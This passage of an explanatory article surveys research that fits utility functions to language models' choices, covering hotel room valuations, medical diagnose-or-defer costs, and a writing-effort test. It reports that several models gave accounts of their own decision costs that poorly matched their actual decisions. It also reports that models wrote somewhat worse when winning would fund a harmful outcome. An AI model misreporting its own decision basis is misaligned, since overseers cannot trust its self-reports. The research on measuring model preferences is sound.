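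| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

These are the models whose choices gave sensible results. Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models but left them out. The smaller models tended to pick the first room regardless of what it offered, and some of their fits implied a preference for higher prices.

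The amounts changed greatly with the prompt. When the prompt included three past choices of the more expensive room, the value of club access rose between 6 and 10 times. When the user was a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access reached HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. This is probably because price barely affected its choices, and the estimate divides by the effect of price. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini took the cheaper room every time. Those choices give no finite estimate, for the same reason that a hundred identical lunches put no upper limit on how much Alice prefers eggplant.

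Such changes don't show that the models lack preferences. The prompt told each model to decide for the user, and a good travel agent should book different rooms for a student and an executive. So the original figures may describe a model's guess about a typical traveller rather than anything it values itself. The wording of the options also affects the valuations, though its effect is harder to interpret. Shortening the description of the hotel club cut Llama's valuation from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Part of that drop may be reasonable, since the shorter version no longer mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, but a hotel could exploit any effect of length alone by writing longer descriptions of its rooms.

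### What models choose and what they say they want

A researcher could skip the fitting and ask a model what it values. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared both approaches on medical decisions about heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying infants. In each case the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, it gave the probability $p$ that the patient was ill. The expected costs of the three decisions are

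$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \text{defer: } c_{\text{defer}},$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness. Suppose these costs are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. The best decision is to rule the illness out at $p = 0.1$, defer at $p = 0.3$ and diagnose at $p = 0.6$. Yamin and colleagues fitted the costs with the logit rule, reported them as ratios, and counted how often the model's actual decision was the best one under those costs. They did the same with the costs that the model itself reported:

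| Model | Fitted costs | Costs reported for the task | Costs reported for the specific patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. But they could adjust only two ratios, and the gap is large for three of the four models, so those models' reports were a poor guide to their decisions. The models' reports often exaggerated how much more weight their decisions gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm.

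The fit also depends on the probabilities the models reported. When Yamin and colleagues changed these at random by about 10% on average, the typical cost ratio moved by at most 2.5%. Some models deferred nearly every time, and near-constant choices reveal little about the strength of a preference, even when the probabilities are accurate.

Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to apply, and used the fitted costs to predict how much the models' decisions would improve if they obeyed. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when the researchers re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, but this is weaker evidence because the prediction then relied on the same decisions it was meant to predict.

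Giving the models the correct probability of illness unexpectedly made them act as if deferring had a higher cost than before. Predictions that assumed fixed costs failed, with a correlation of −0.26. Allowing for the change raised the correlation to 0.75. If beliefs and costs were separate, better probabilities should have improved decisions predictably without changing the costs. The fitted costs therefore partly reflected how the prompt presented the uncertainty.

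### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman tested their fitted utilities on behaviour that involves no choice between outcomes. They asked the seven models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other with an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two resulting texts without knowing which prompt had produced which.

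With 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The researchers used other prompts to check that the models could do better and that the judges would notice:

| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
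| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Larger differences in utility didn't increase the effect. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better writing than a competition with no stated outcome. The result on the essays was the same when the models could reason before answering.

The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, which shows that the sponsor's plans affected their writing. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the effect may come from that training rather than from the fitted rankings.

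High accuracy on held-out choices shows that a utility function summarises a model's answers to one kind of question. In these experiments, the function did not help predict how well the model would work when the same outcomes depended on its performance. To claim that a model pursues an outcome, a researcher needs evidence of how the model behaves when its performance affects that outcome.

### The case for calling them preferences

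Economists don't usually ask consumers to pass such a test. They infer that a shopper prefers coffee to tea from what the shopper buys, whether or not the shopper would work harder for coffee. People also aren't especially consistent across situations. Liang cites a study by Einav and colleagues in which just over 30% of people made financial decisions in six domains that fitted a single attitude to risk. We wouldn't conclude that the others had no preferences about risk. If a preference is a stable pattern in choices, many language models have preferences, and some of those preferences are more regular than people's.

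Effort is also a narrow measure of what an agent cares about. A conscientious translator may care deeply which charity receives the prize money and still translate equally well for either, and a model trained to be helpful might behave the same way. This defence is only partly convincing, because the appeals for effort show that the models could have done better, but they didn't do so for outcomes they had ranked far higher. But a preference that never affects effort could still do harm through the model's choices, for example if a hospital lets it decide which patients to treat first.

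Some fitted preferences also predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Yamin and colleagues' correlation of 0.56 is similar evidence, since they fitted the costs before giving the new instructions. We would not expect either result if the fitted preferences only summarised answers to the original questions.

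This supports treating the fits as preferences that apply to similar decisions, a weaker claim than saying that a model has goals it pursues wherever it can. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost, and those models may behave differently. If a researcher suspects that a model values lives in one country above lives in another, a good test would fit utilities to the model's explicit choices, then use them to predict how it divides money in a draft aid budget when it hasn't been asked to compare countries. The predictions would need to be more accurate than those from simpler explanations, such as that the model favours poorer countries or whichever country the prompt mentions first.
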